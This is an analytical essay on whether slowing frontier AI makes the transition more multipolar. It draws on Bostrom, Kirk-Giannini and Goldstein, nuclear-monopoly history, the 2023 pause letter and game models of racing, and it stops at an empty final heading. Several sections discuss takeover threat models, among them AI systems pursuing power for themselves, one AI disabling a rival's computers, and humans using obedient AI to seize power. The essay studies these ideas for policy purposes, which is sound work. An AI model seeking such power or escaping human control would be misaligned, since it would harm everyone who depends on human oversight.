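# Does slowing frontier AI development make the transition more multipolar, and is that safer?

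## What slowing down and a multipolar transition mean

People who propose slowing the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time, usually cite safety. A delay would give researchers more time to learn how to control the systems, and governments more time to make rules for them. It may also change who holds the technology once it becomes very powerful, because followers keep learning from the leader and chips get cheaper. A country that started late may reach that point at the same time as the country that started first. Writers on AI policy use "the transition" to mean the period in which AI goes from human-level research ability to far beyond it. They call the transition multipolar if several developers or states hold comparably advanced AI during it, and unipolar if only one does.

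Even if slowing down makes the transition more multipolar, that doesn't settle whether several near-equal holders are safer than one. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought a slower transition would make a multipolar outcome more likely, but found it very doubtful that such an outcome was desirable. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein lean the other way on desirability in a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem. Suppose that one in ten advanced AI systems shares humanity's values. If a single system wins out, humanity has a ten percent chance of a good outcome. If a large population of systems remains, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side, and people may be able to survive as junior members of a coalition.

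That argument works only if the systems turn out well or badly independently of one another. But developers who reach the frontier by copying each other's methods would probably copy each other's mistakes too, and copying is one of the main ways a delay could produce more contenders. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also concede that a long war between AI systems could destroy humanity as a bystander. Their recommendations all aim to promote multipolarity, and they tell readers who prefer a single holder to reverse each one.

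Safety here means avoiding both the loss of human control over AI systems and a takeover by the people who control very advanced AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists the second as a separate danger, and it would remain even if there were only a single, perfectly obedient system.

### What to count

"Several contenders" can mean several companies, several states or several AI systems, and one of these counts can change while the others stay the same. If a government took over three leading companies on its territory, control would pass from three companies to one government, but the technology would be the same and the number of states at the frontier would still be one. Bostrom expected governments to try something like this with any project that looked close to the transition.

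Counting AI systems gives different answers again. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a reader's guide to Bostrom's chapter on the subject, points out that copies of one AI could together outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone control of the world, because different people might control the copies. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, is a mild version of this, since a great many people can hold the same system. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein count systems and assume that each pursues power for itself, so their conclusions don't carry over directly to a world in which three companies each run obedient AI.

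The number of contenders also depends on when they are counted, since several may arrive together and only one remain. Bostrom imagined two projects that come through the transition a few days apart, with neither able to dominate the other. Research then runs at machine speed, and after a second breakthrough, a lead of a few days is enough for the front-runner to take everything. A report from the research organisation RAND describes an economic route to the same result, which it calls decisive economic advantage. The leader earns money from capable AI and uses it to buy more AI, and its lead grows until the others can no longer catch up. Contenders could also merge peacefully. Bostrom used the word "singleton" for any single agency able to solve the world's major coordination problems, including a set of global rules with effective enforcement. By that definition, a strong enough treaty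 among rivals would make the world unipolar, even if several companies still built AI under it.

The number can also rise after arrival, if the first holder doesn't use its lead and others follow.

### Lag, gap and the length of the transition

Two common measures show how far a follower is behind the leader. Calendar lag is the time since the leader reached the follower's current capability. The capability gap is how much better the leader's systems are at the same moment. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, gives both for 3 December 2026: the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the best publicly available proprietary one, and scored 337 against 368 on a common index.

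A lag can stay constant, or even shrink, while the gap widens, because the gap also depends on the pace of progress. When progress is slow, a three-month lag may be hardly noticeable. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. At ten times the usual pace, a three-month lag would amount to two and a half years of ordinary progress.

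A third quantity, catch-up time, is how long the leader could stop completely before the follower caught up. It can be longer or shorter than the calendar lag. A follower that depends on the leader's published methods and model outputs would slow down once new ones stopped appearing. A follower with more computing power than the leader had at the same stage might need less time than the lag.

Bostrom argues that the number of contenders depends on how the lag between projects compares with the length of the transition. If the transition takes days or weeks, the leading project will almost certainly finish before any other begins. If it takes many years, several projects will probably be going through it at the same time. A transition of intermediate length could go either way. To estimate realistic lags, Bostrom looked at six Cold War technology races, including nuclear weapons, satellites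 and long-range missiles, and found that the runner-up trailed by between one month and five years.

If a follower is six months behind the leader and the transition takes three months, the leader finishes three months before the follower begins. If the transition takes ten years, they overlap for nine and a half years.

Suppose the transition multiplies capability about a thousandfold, which is ten doublings, at a steady rate. If capability doubles every *d* months, a lag of *L* months makes the leader 2^(L/d) times as capable as the follower. If the transition takes ten years, capability doubles once a year, and a six-month lag leaves the leader about 1.4 times as capable. If it takes one year, the same lag is worth five doublings, a factor of 32. If it takes three months, the leader completes the entire thousandfold rise before the follower starts. Real capability has no such unit, but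 a given lag still leaves a larger gap when the transition is faster.

The rate of progress need not be steady, and Bostrom thought it probably wouldn't be. Progress could speed up sharply once the AI contributed more to its own improvement than its developers and the outside world did. In one of his examples, the transition lasts a year and the lag is again six months, so the two projects overlap for half a year. But each project takes nine months to reach the point where the AI drives its own improvement, and three more to finish. The leader therefore finishes three months before the follower reaches that point. On this view, the length of the steepest stretch is what counts, so a ten-year transition with most of its growth in the last three months would behave much like a three-month one.

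The lag can also change over time. Bostrom compared the leader to a cyclist facing a headwind, since followers can copy what the leader had to discover. But a follower that falls too far behind may not be able to absorb the new advances with its older technology.

### Decisive strategic advantage

A lead in AI matters most when it is large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. Bostrom called this a decisive strategic advantage and defined it as enough for complete world domination. A cautious government with such an advantage might well not use it if trying meant a fair chance of being destroyed as well as a fair chance of winning everything.

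Some people doubt that any one project could get so far. In a guest contribution to Grace's guide, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that new technologies normally spread, because a small group with a better technique still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined and usually earns most by selling what it has. He estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else. This is a good reason to doubt that a small secret project could succeed, but a weaker reason to doubt that a very rich developer could, because the required rise shrinks as the budget grows. With a hundred billion dollars, it would be a hundredfold by the same arithmetic.

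Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts of AI development, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that even a gradual transition spread over many projects could end with one of them dominant. The transition he described would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run ten to a hundred times faster, so a six-month lag would correspond to between five and fifty years of industrial change. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later wrote that a key argument of the original had an important flaw, and offered an improved version. The comparison also depends on how quickly knowledge spreads. As Bostrom noted, if diffusion (the movement of methods, model outputs, people and stolen secrets from leader to followers) speeds up as much as research does, the lag shrinks in proportion and the advantage disappears.

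Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reach a result that at first looks incompatible with Bostrom's. In their simplest model the first advanced AI plans an attack that would permanently disable the second, and the second prepares a defence. Write *A* for the time an attack takes, *D* for the time a defence takes and *L* for the lag. The outcome is unipolar when

A < L + D.

The transition takes the same time for both systems, so its length cancels out of the comparison. With an average lag of 60 units of time, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3, a unipolar outcome is nearly certain. With a lag of 15, an attack time of 30 and the same defence time, the probability of that outcome is about 0.3 percent.

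The conflict with Bostrom is smaller than it looks. How long an attack takes surely depends on how much stronger the attacker is, and for a given lag, a slower transition leaves the attacker less far ahead. The length of the transition cancels out of the formula, but it still matters because it affects the attack time. The number of contenders at arrival also affects how many remain, because in the more elaborate versions of the model, attacking becomes less attractive when there are more rivals to defeat and when no system can be sure it is in front.

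### Four ways to slow down

Whether a slowdown adds contenders depends heavily on who slows.

If the leader slows alone, the follower gains on it and may draw level, leaving two contenders instead of one. If the leader waits even longer, the follower overtakes it and may become the only contender. Zach Stein-Perlman, in *How to think about slowing AI* (2023), rated a lone slowdown by a safety-conscious leading lab as bad, roughly because it makes that lab irrelevant. It is less clear how quickly rivals would catch up. Labs publish research and leak some by accident, and a leader that stops producing results has less to publish or leak. One reader of the essay doubted that rivals would always catch up, since the big labs also attract the talent and enthusiasm that keep the whole field moving. Few leaders are likely to slow alone. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees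 of frontier AI companies describe each company and country as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally.

A rule that slows all the firms of one country roughly preserves their ranking among themselves but narrows their lead over foreign firms. The number of states at the frontier may then rise from one to two. Stein-Perlman expected a short American moratorium to increase the number of leading labs, especially outside the United States, and a long one to let labs it didn't cover take the lead.

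The effect of an agreement that slows everyone is the hardest to predict. If every developer goes at half speed, the transition takes twice as long, but a follower also needs twice as long to cover the same distance, so the ratio in Bostrom's argument doesn't change. The number of contenders can then change only through things the agreement doesn't slow, such as the spread of know-how or the falling price of chips. A ceiling on capability or computing power, by contrast, stops the leader first and lets the followers catch up to just below the ceiling. Some advocates want several contenders. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports a proposal for a verified slowdown by the United States and China, with "multiple companies across multiple countries scaling slowly and safely". Stein-Perlman warned that if such a treaty collapsed, progress might resume faster and in more places than if nobody had signed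 it.

Slowing only the followers, which a country can try to do by refusing to sell them chips, lengthens their lag behind the leader and makes a single holder of frontier AI more likely. It doesn't slow the frontier, but it can make a later slowdown easier, because a leader with a long lead can give up some of it to be more cautious and still stay ahead.

Timing matters for all four. Stein-Perlman thought it would be great for all leading labs to slow down together when dangerous systems were close, but bad for them to do so in 2023, because they would use up their lead too early. Slowing down during the transition lengthens it, which by Bostrom's reasoning makes several contenders more likely. A pause before the transition only postpones it, and may shorten it if unused hardware and methods accumulate in the meantime, which is known as an overhang. Bostrom expected cheap, plentiful hardware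 to help small projects compete with large ones and also to make the transition more abrupt. An early pause could therefore increase the number of developers competing when the transition begins, but reduce the number who are still level when it ends.

### The position in December 2026

The three leading AI developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are American. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) contrasts these "three frontier champions" with a changing group of dozens in China. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the leaders' released models, though the leaders' private models may be further ahead. The leading firms believe they could be close to automating AI research, which is where the transition would begin. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that in September the four biggest labs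 endorsed a slower pace of development.

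## The atomic bomb: how one country's monopoly ended

From July 1945 until August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Those four years are probably the closest historical parallel to a unipolar outcome in AI, since one state held a new and very powerful technology that its main rival badly wanted. The monopoly ended when the Soviet Union tested a bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949, and three more countries followed over the next fifteen years. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) gives the dates when each of the five countries reached the bomb and two later technologies.

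| | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | France | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 1952 | 1960 | 1964 |
| Hydrogen bomb | 1952 | 1953 | 1957 | 1968 | 1967 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1959 | 1960 | 1968 (bought from the US) | 1985 | 1971 |

The Soviet Union was four years behind the United States on the first atomic bomb but only one year behind on the missile. Its lag on the hydrogen bomb depends on what counts as one. The Soviet test of August 1953 came nine months after the first American one, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, but most of its power came from ordinary fission, and the Soviet Union didn't have a true hydrogen bomb until 1955. China tested its first atomic bomb four years after France but developed both the hydrogen bomb and the missile before France did.

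### What American officials expected

In September 1945, General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, the American-led wartime programme that built the bomb, estimated that the Soviet Union would need up to ten years to build its own. By November he was telling the Senate it would take 15 to 20. In 1948, as War on the Rocks recounts, he wrote that the Soviet Union would need at least a decade even if the Americans had sent it complete blueprints on the day of victory over Japan. Some of the project's physicists made more accurate estimates. Leo Szilard said six years, and Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz expected a Soviet bomb around 1951.

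In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the historian Gordin points out that people with more secret information tended to make worse forecasts. Groves knew that a trust he had helped set up controlled 97 percent of the world's known uranium, and how much industry a bomb required. Both obstacles slowed the Soviet programme, but Groves underrated how far Stalin would go to overcome them, by stripping factories from Eastern Europe and starving the civilian economy. He also seems to have left Soviet spying out of his estimates.

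The CIA's forecasts were no better, and *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) shows that they became more precise but less accurate over time. In October 1946 its analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they had settled on mid-1953 as the most probable date, and they repeated it on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents, found that they gave the same date again on 20 September, after American aircraft had collected radioactive dust from the explosion.

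The analysts had evidence that should have changed their minds. A source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, while the whole United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure had no use outside nuclear work. The shipments implied that the Soviet Union could be making as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts concluded that this was impossible because pre-war geological surveys showed too little ore.

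Mid-1953 was a poor forecast for the first Soviet test but a fair one for the first real Soviet arsenal. According to Burr, the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable bombs at the end of 1951 and began producing them in quantity in 1953. The first test made it the second nuclear state in a day, but it took far longer to close the gap with the United States.

### What let the Soviet Union catch up

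Published physics gave every major power the same start. The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered nuclear fission in December 1938 and published it almost at once. Szilard tried to persuade other physicists not to publish research on chain reactions, but a team in Paris published measurements in the spring of 1939 showing that one was possible. Later secrecy also revealed information, because Soviet scientists noticed in 1940 that well-known American names had disappeared from the journals and correctly inferred that the research had become secret.

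One of the most valuable secrets was that a bomb could be built. Ord compares a government before 1945 to a bidder in an auction where every bidder pays and a bid that is too low wins nothing. Hiroshima removed any doubt that a bomb was possible. According to a review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb in The New York Review of Books, Stalin immediately ordered a crash programme, and its scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, could have anything he asked for.

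Spies gave the Soviet Union much of the method for building the bomb. One Soviet estimate is that they passed on 10,000 typed pages. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, handed over a very detailed account of the plutonium bomb in October 1945. Spying is usually estimated to have saved one to two years. Without it, the Soviet Union would have tested a bomb in 1950 or 1951, still well before the date the CIA had predicted.

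Britain's case suggests that knowing the secrets was not enough to build a bomb quickly. Its scientists had worked openly at Los Alamos as allies, yet Britain did not test a bomb until 1952. Scientific work made up only 8 percent of the Manhattan Project's cost, and most of the rest went into plants that any other country had to build for itself. Gordin notes that no country has built a bomb faster than the three and a half years the Americans took. The Soviet Union took four years from Hiroshima, even though it had a working design almost from the start.

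Uranium was the one input that the United States could try to deny its rivals. It controlled nearly all the known high-grade ore, which was at least half uranium, while Soviet ore was often as little as 1 or 2 percent. American analysts were confident that this shortage, together with restrictions on equipment exports, had contained the Soviet programme. But the Soviet Union captured German uranium, which by Kurchatov's account brought its first plutonium reactor forward by about a year. It then turned to low-grade ore, which is too common for any country to control for long, and mined it in the Urals and Central Asia, partly with prison labour.

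We can only guess how a slower American programme would have changed all this, though one slow period offers some evidence. Until late 1942, a badly managed committee with little money ran the American effort, and Britain meanwhile got ahead on the theory. The British sent their findings to the Americans, but the committee's chairman filed them away without showing them to his scientists.

If the first American test had come two years later, in 1947, the physics would still have been public, the uranium would have been in the same places, and Soviet industry would have had two more years to recover from the war. But Hiroshima would not have convinced Stalin in 1945 that the bomb mattered, and Fuchs would have had less to pass on. The Soviet bomb would probably have been delayed by less than two years, so the monopoly would have been shorter.

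An American slowdown after August 1945, by contrast, would have barely changed the date of the first Soviet test, and the United States would have lost part of its lead in the number of bombs and in later weapons. By that October the Soviet Union knew that the bomb worked and how to build one, and it did not depend on any later American work.

### Attempts to keep the number down

In 1946 the United States offered to end its monopoly by giving up its atomic weapons once international controls were in place. A group of advisers that included Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos, had concluded that inspection alone could not stop the spread of bombs. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) recounts how they proposed an international authority that would control all the world's uranium and thorium from the mine onwards. If the plan had worked,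 the result would have been close to what Bostrom calls a singleton.

President Truman's appointee, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He added provisions that violators would face punishment and that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment.

The plan failed largely over who would go first. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and hand over its uranium while the Americans still had bombs. It wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs before any controls began, but the United States refused to disarm on a promise. Negotiations continued until the Soviet test made them pointless. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) conclude that radical schemes for control can win broad support when a technology threatens everyone's existence, but that this support can be "tenuous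 and cynical". Signore Galilei suspects that partial, targeted enforcement is far more feasible than a powerful monopoly. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957 with much weaker powers, is the obvious example of such enforcement.

The other way to keep a monopoly is to attack whoever is about to break it. The political scientist Scott Sagan collected the evidence on this in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Sagan and Waltz, 2003), a book-length debate with Kenneth Waltz. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann recommended preventive war on the Soviet Union, and senior American officers kept arguing for it well after the Soviets tested their first bomb in 1949. President Truman rejected the idea in public and in 1950 dismissed a general who had promoted it to the press. President Eisenhower also questioned it in 1954, asking a group of officers,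 "Gain such a victory, and what do you do with it?"

In the early 1960s American officials considered destroying China's nuclear sites before it had a bomb, and asked whether the Soviet Union would help. It refused, and the Americans dropped the plan partly because they feared Soviet retaliation. In 1969 the Soviet Union considered striking China, and an American nuclear alert helped to stop it. Before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, only the American government's own judgement had restrained it from using its nuclear weapons, but by the 1960s each superpower also restrained the other.

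A later treaty worked better than either approach. In 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, President Kennedy feared that there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspection. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a pledge from the five recognised nuclear powers to work towards disarmament. Today nine states have the bomb: those five; India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty; and North Korea, which joined and left. It is hard to say how much credit the treaty deserves, because American and Soviet protection also gave many allies less reason to build their own bombs.

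### Waltz and Sagan on whether more is safer

Waltz thought the fear of further spread was mostly misplaced. Waltz (1981) argued that a state will not attack a nuclear-armed rival unless it is sure of destroying every warhead, which it almost never is. In 1962 American air commanders promised that a strike would destroy 90 percent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but would not guarantee the rest. Waltz concluded that a small, well-hidden force is enough to deter even a superpower. His evidence was that the major powers had fought no general war since 1945, and that nuclear rivals had been careful with each other in Cuba and along the Soviet–Chinese border. He also thought that nuclear threats had worked better when only one country could make them.

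Waltz held that a bipolar world is safer than a multipolar one, because two great powers each know exactly whom to watch, while among three or more, alliances shift and states misjudge one another's strength. He could welcome new nuclear states because he was sure none would become a third superpower, and he wanted them to arrive slowly. If several states caught up with the leader in AI within a few months, the result would be much closer to the world he considered dangerous.

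Sagan replied that armed forces, with their own routines and interests, decide how a state handles its weapons. Deterrence requires that no state attacks a rival that is building its first bombs, that each side's weapons can survive an attack, and that none go off by mistake. Sagan found problems with all three even in the United States, where civilian control of the military is strong.

During the Cuban missile crisis, the Strategic Air Command put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at a base in California and launched the tenth on a routine test. Officers in Montana rigged their missiles so they could fire them without authorisation, and someone later altered the evidence to hide this from their superiors. On 28 October the air defence command received a false warning that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, because a radar operator had loaded a training tape. The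 navy's leaders had resisted building missile submarines, which turned out to be the hardest weapons to destroy. China, which tested its first bomb in 1964, had no secure means of retaliation until the early 1980s.

Waltz replied to such worries that every nuclear state had at first had crude weapons and kept control of them, and that new nuclear states would have every reason to be just as careful. Sagan objected that this describes how sensible states ought to behave, which doesn't predict how they will behave. New nuclear rivals often share a border, which leaves them only minutes to decide whether a warning is real. *Kenneth Waltz* (2009), a post on the blog Arms Control Wonk, called the debate an unfair fight because Sagan needs to be right only once, while Waltz needs to be right every time.

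The decades since haven't settled whether Waltz is right. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, as he would expect. But even if the chance of a nuclear war had been one in 200 every year since 1949, there would have been a 68 percent chance of seeing none by 2026. The end of the monopoly also did harm. Burr writes that having the bomb emboldened Stalin to support North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950.

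Sagan's case also has a gap, because the danger depends on how each state keeps its weapons as well as on how many states have them. His most alarming examples come from the largest arsenals, which crews kept ready to launch at short notice. He advised the United States and Russia to copy some of the newer nuclear states, which had few weapons and stored the parts separately.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

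Some of this history applies fairly directly to AI. A leader can badly overestimate its lead, especially when it judges a rival by the obstacles it faced itself. Once one project visibly succeeds, everyone else learns that the effort is worthwhile. Ord guesses that even an AI project with security as tight as Los Alamos's would leak its key ideas within two months to two years. A leader that planned to leave its safety work until just before the decisive step would then have almost no time for it.

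Copying is much easier in AI, however. A stolen bomb design was useless without reactors or enrichment plants, whereas a thief who has a trained model's parameters and enough chips can run it straight away. Industrial effort still matters in AI because building a successor takes large data centres, but it doesn't protect the models the leader already has.

Bomb programmes were also easier to observe than AI development. An American flight picked up dust from the Soviet test five days after it. Training a model leaves no such trace. Data centres are large and use a lot of electricity, but outsiders cannot easily tell what the chips are computing. Any agreement to limit AI would have to solve that problem.

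Before the war uranium had few uses besides making a yellow pigment, so an international authority could have taken over the mines with little effect on other industries. AI chips run ordinary commercial services, so a similar authority would have to supervise a large part of the economy. AI companies also sell access to their models, which lets followers earn their own revenue and study the leader's models. The bomb had already destroyed two cities when Baruch spoke. BlueDot's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* notes that a future technology may give no such warning before governments have to act.

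Bombs do not improve themselves, and this is the difference from AI that matters most for the choice between one holder and several. Waltz thought it made no difference that the United States had ten thousand warheads and the Soviet Union six thousand, because either could destroy the other after absorbing an attack. He contrasted missiles with battleships. The range and firepower of Britain's *Dreadnought*, launched in 1906, made every older battleship obsolete, but a better missile does not make an enemy's existing missiles obsolete.

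AI may turn out to be more like the battleship than the bomb. If AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, a lead of a few months could grow until the leader was able to disable a rival's computers, or even find its hidden missiles. The follower's AI would then deter nobody, although rivals might still restrain each other by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Waltz's case for several holders depends on a small force being enough to deter, and nobody has shown that this would be true of AI. Sagan's argument about organisations doesn't depend on this, and it also applies to the companies and governments that run AI systems.

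## The six-month pause proposed in 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the strongest AI model open to the public. The letter, which more than 31,000 people signed, called on all labs to stop training models "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't agree quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules for advanced AI, which outside auditors would check.

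Labs could keep selling their existing models, doing research, and training models no more powerful than GPT-4. The letter didn't define "more powerful". Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as the measure, so that a pause could apply to runs above some threshold.

Few people defended the proposal as written. In September 2023 a member of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a written debate on pausing AI. Many participants had signed the letter, but the organisers couldn't find anyone to argue for a plain six-month pause. In *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the debate, the blogger Scott Alexander (2023) called the letter a watered-down compromise that people had signed to show support for one of the stronger positions behind it. He wrote that most people thought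 the companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway.

### Who a ceiling holds back

A ceiling stops the leader first, so how much a follower gains depends on how far behind it is. Suppose the leader stops for six months when one follower is four months behind and another is twelve months behind. The first follower reaches the ceiling after four months and waits there with the leader. By the end of the pause, the second is only six months behind. The institute acknowledged that the pause would bind "a very small pool of actors". It answered the objection that other countries would catch up by saying that six months was too short for that.

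A March 2026 essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, cites an estimate that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, if the leader stopped, a developer with a tenth of its computing power would take a little over two years to catch up, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. In six months the requirement falls by only 40 percent, so a follower relying on better methods alone would need to start with about 60 percent of the leader's computing power to catch up during the pause. The estimate is uncertain, so the true share could be anywhere from 44 to 74 percent. A follower that also bought more chips could start with less.

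So the institute was probably right about developers that were far behind, but not about those close to the frontier. In 2023, Stein-Perlman was wary of slowing OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic because he thought they had only a small lead over Meta, Inflection and others.

A ceiling would still leave the leader with some advantages. During the six months it could improve its methods, install more chips and prepare a much larger training run to begin the day the pause ended. A follower that caught up during the pause would stay level only until that run finished. If the leader wasn't going to start a big run within six months anyway, the pause would not have slowed it or helped its followers. No leading lab paused, but several competitors matched GPT-4 within about a year anyway.

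### The overhang argument

The best-known objection to the letter, as Alexander reports it, is that a short pause would make things worse once it ended. AI improves because researchers find better methods and because chips get faster and cheaper. A ban on the largest training runs might slow the search for better methods very slightly, since researchers would have fewer big models to test ideas on, but it wouldn't slow improvements in chips at all. After six months, a given budget would therefore buy a more powerful system than before. All the companies would rush to build one, and progress that would have been gradual would come in a single jump. Gradual progress seems safer because developers can find and fix faults in weaker systems before they build stronger ones.

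The argument includes little about how big the jump would be. Matthew Barnett, a researcher who took part in the debate, noted that the price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. At that rate, the same budget would buy only 12 to 19 percent more computing after six months. Better methods would add more, a factor of about 1.7 over six months at the rate Carlsmith cites, for a combined factor of a little under two. Most of the overhang from a six-month pause would therefore come from methods, which get only a passing mention in the argument.

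It is less clear whether methods would keep improving at that rate. Carlsmith expects them to improve more slowly in a pause that significantly reduced work on AI and the computing power available for experiments. If so, a stricter pause would make this part of the overhang smaller. The 2023 letter would have allowed nearly all experiments, so this effect matters more for longer and stricter pauses.

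Spending could have produced a much larger jump than either. In April 2023, Stein-Perlman estimated that a leading model's final training run cost about $40 million. The big technology companies were then worth around a trillion dollars each and could have paid for a run ten times as large. In that sense, a big overhang existed before anyone proposed a pause, and it was going to shrink as the companies spent more. If they had kept ordering chips during a pause, they would have ended it with larger data centres and been free to use all the new capacity at once.

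The argument assumes that companies would have kept ordering chips during the pause. That is reasonable for six months, because companies order chips and plan data centres well in advance. It is doubtful for a pause of several years, because investors would fund fewer chips if they didn't expect companies to be allowed to use them, and chipmakers would then have less money to develop better ones.

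A hardware overhang could raise or lower the number of developers at the frontier after a pause. Cheap hardware helps small projects compete, as Bostrom expected, but the developers with the most chips can advance the furthest. After a six-month pause, the same few companies as before would almost certainly have owned the most chips.

Many campaigners reply that they never wanted a short pause. Holly Elmore, who led protests outside Meta's San Francisco office, told Alexander that people like her mostly want a pause long enough for safety research to work or for governments to regulate. A pause that ends only when it is safe to continue need not lead to a sudden jump.

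The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in the debate that progress in countries outside the pause limits how long the pause can last. As those countries start to catch up, she argued, political pressure to lift the pause grows, and lifting it gradually becomes difficult. Stein-Perlman similarly worried that the United States would notice China catching up and drop the pause early, just when the labs had most to gain from the computing power they had built up.

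### Why more labs might be worse

When Stein-Perlman warned against increasing "multipolarity", he meant something narrower than a multipolar transition. He was counting the labs near the frontier, and how small the leads between them were, including in the years before very powerful AI exists. He gave four reasons for thinking that more labs are worse:

- Labs that compete closely push progress faster.
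- More labs find it harder to coordinate, for instance on slowing down together.
- A lab with rivals close behind has less time and money to spare for making its systems safe.
- Every additional lab is another one that might do something catastrophic.

If each lab has an independent 5 percent chance of making a catastrophic mistake, the chance that at least one lab makes one is 5 percent with one lab and about 23 percent with five.

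Stein-Perlman admitted that racing between labs is poorly understood, which weakens the first and third reasons, since both depend on how labs respond to competition. The fourth does not, but it assumes that one lab alone could cause a catastrophe, which he also called uncertain.

The second reason seems to have mattered most to him. He explained in an email to Alexander that he wanted the leading labs to be on good enough terms to avoid racing near the end, and thought this more likely if there were few of them, all in the West and ideally in the United States. His concern about China was mostly about this, rather than about its values being worse or its labs less careful.

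The AI researcher Quintin Pope thought the biggest threat from AI was that it would centralise power in dictators or corporations, because AI systems may serve them more loyally than people do. He opposed rules that would leave AI to a few big and supposedly safer companies, but would support rules that made it easier for small labs to catch up. Limiting the leading labs makes it easier for others to catch up. Stein-Perlman counted this effect as a drawback of the pause, but Pope would presumably have counted it as a benefit.

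### Katja Grace's case for slowing down

Three months before the letter, Grace (2022) argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people worried about AI dismissed slowing it far too easily. One of her points was that countries often hold back technologies over concerns about safety or ethics, as they have with nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed half a million people a year worldwide. Competing countries arrived at similar limits on cloning and gene-edited babies without any explicit agreement.

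These examples show that economic value alone doesn't force a technology forward. They are weaker evidence about a technology that might let one country dominate the others, since countries that declined to clone people didn't risk being dominated. Biological weapons are a closer parallel. Grace lists them among the technologies the world has held back, but as Carlsmith points out, the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme for years after the convention banning them, which had no effective means of verification.

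Grace's other argument was that AI may not be an arms race at all. In her model of an ordinary arms race, building weapons costs one unit, and a country that builds while its rival doesn't takes everything the rival has, which is ten units. She then changed the game so that if anyone builds, there is a 50 percent chance that both countries lose everything. Her rules give these average payoffs for one country:

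| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Arms race: build | 9 | −1 |
| Arms race: hold back | 0 | −10 |
| Even chance of catastrophe: build | −1 | −6 |
| Even chance of catastrophe: hold back | 0 | −10 |

In the arms race, a country does better by building whether or not its rival builds. With an even chance of catastrophe, it does better by doing the same as its rival, whether that is building or holding back.

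The result doesn't require a 50 percent risk. If the chance of catastrophe is *p*, a country that builds alone has an expected payoff of 9 − 20*p*, which is worse than holding back once *p* is above 45 percent. If the rival is building, joining in is better until *p* reaches 90 percent. Grace stressed that the payoffs are made up, and that extinction would be far more than ten times as bad as the cost of building AI. If catastrophe means a loss of 100 units and losing to the rival still means a loss of ten, mutual restraint becomes stable at a risk of about 8 percent. People who think the risk is 10 percent and people who think it is 50 percent could then both have reason to hold back, if they trusted the other side to do the same.

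Carlsmith makes the same point with different numbers, and compares the situation to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it. A country that expects its rival to race has a reason to race too. Carlsmith adds that the model could fail if one actor doesn't believe in the danger, because that actor will build regardless of what the others do and won't want an agreement. The more contenders there are near the frontier, the more likely it is that at least one thinks this way.

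Grace responded to the claim that the United States can't slow down because China would push ahead. If that is the only obstacle, she argued, China is in an excellent position to reduce the risk, because it could propose that both countries slow down and the United States would agree. Her argument works if both governments take the danger seriously.

### How much of the delay would last

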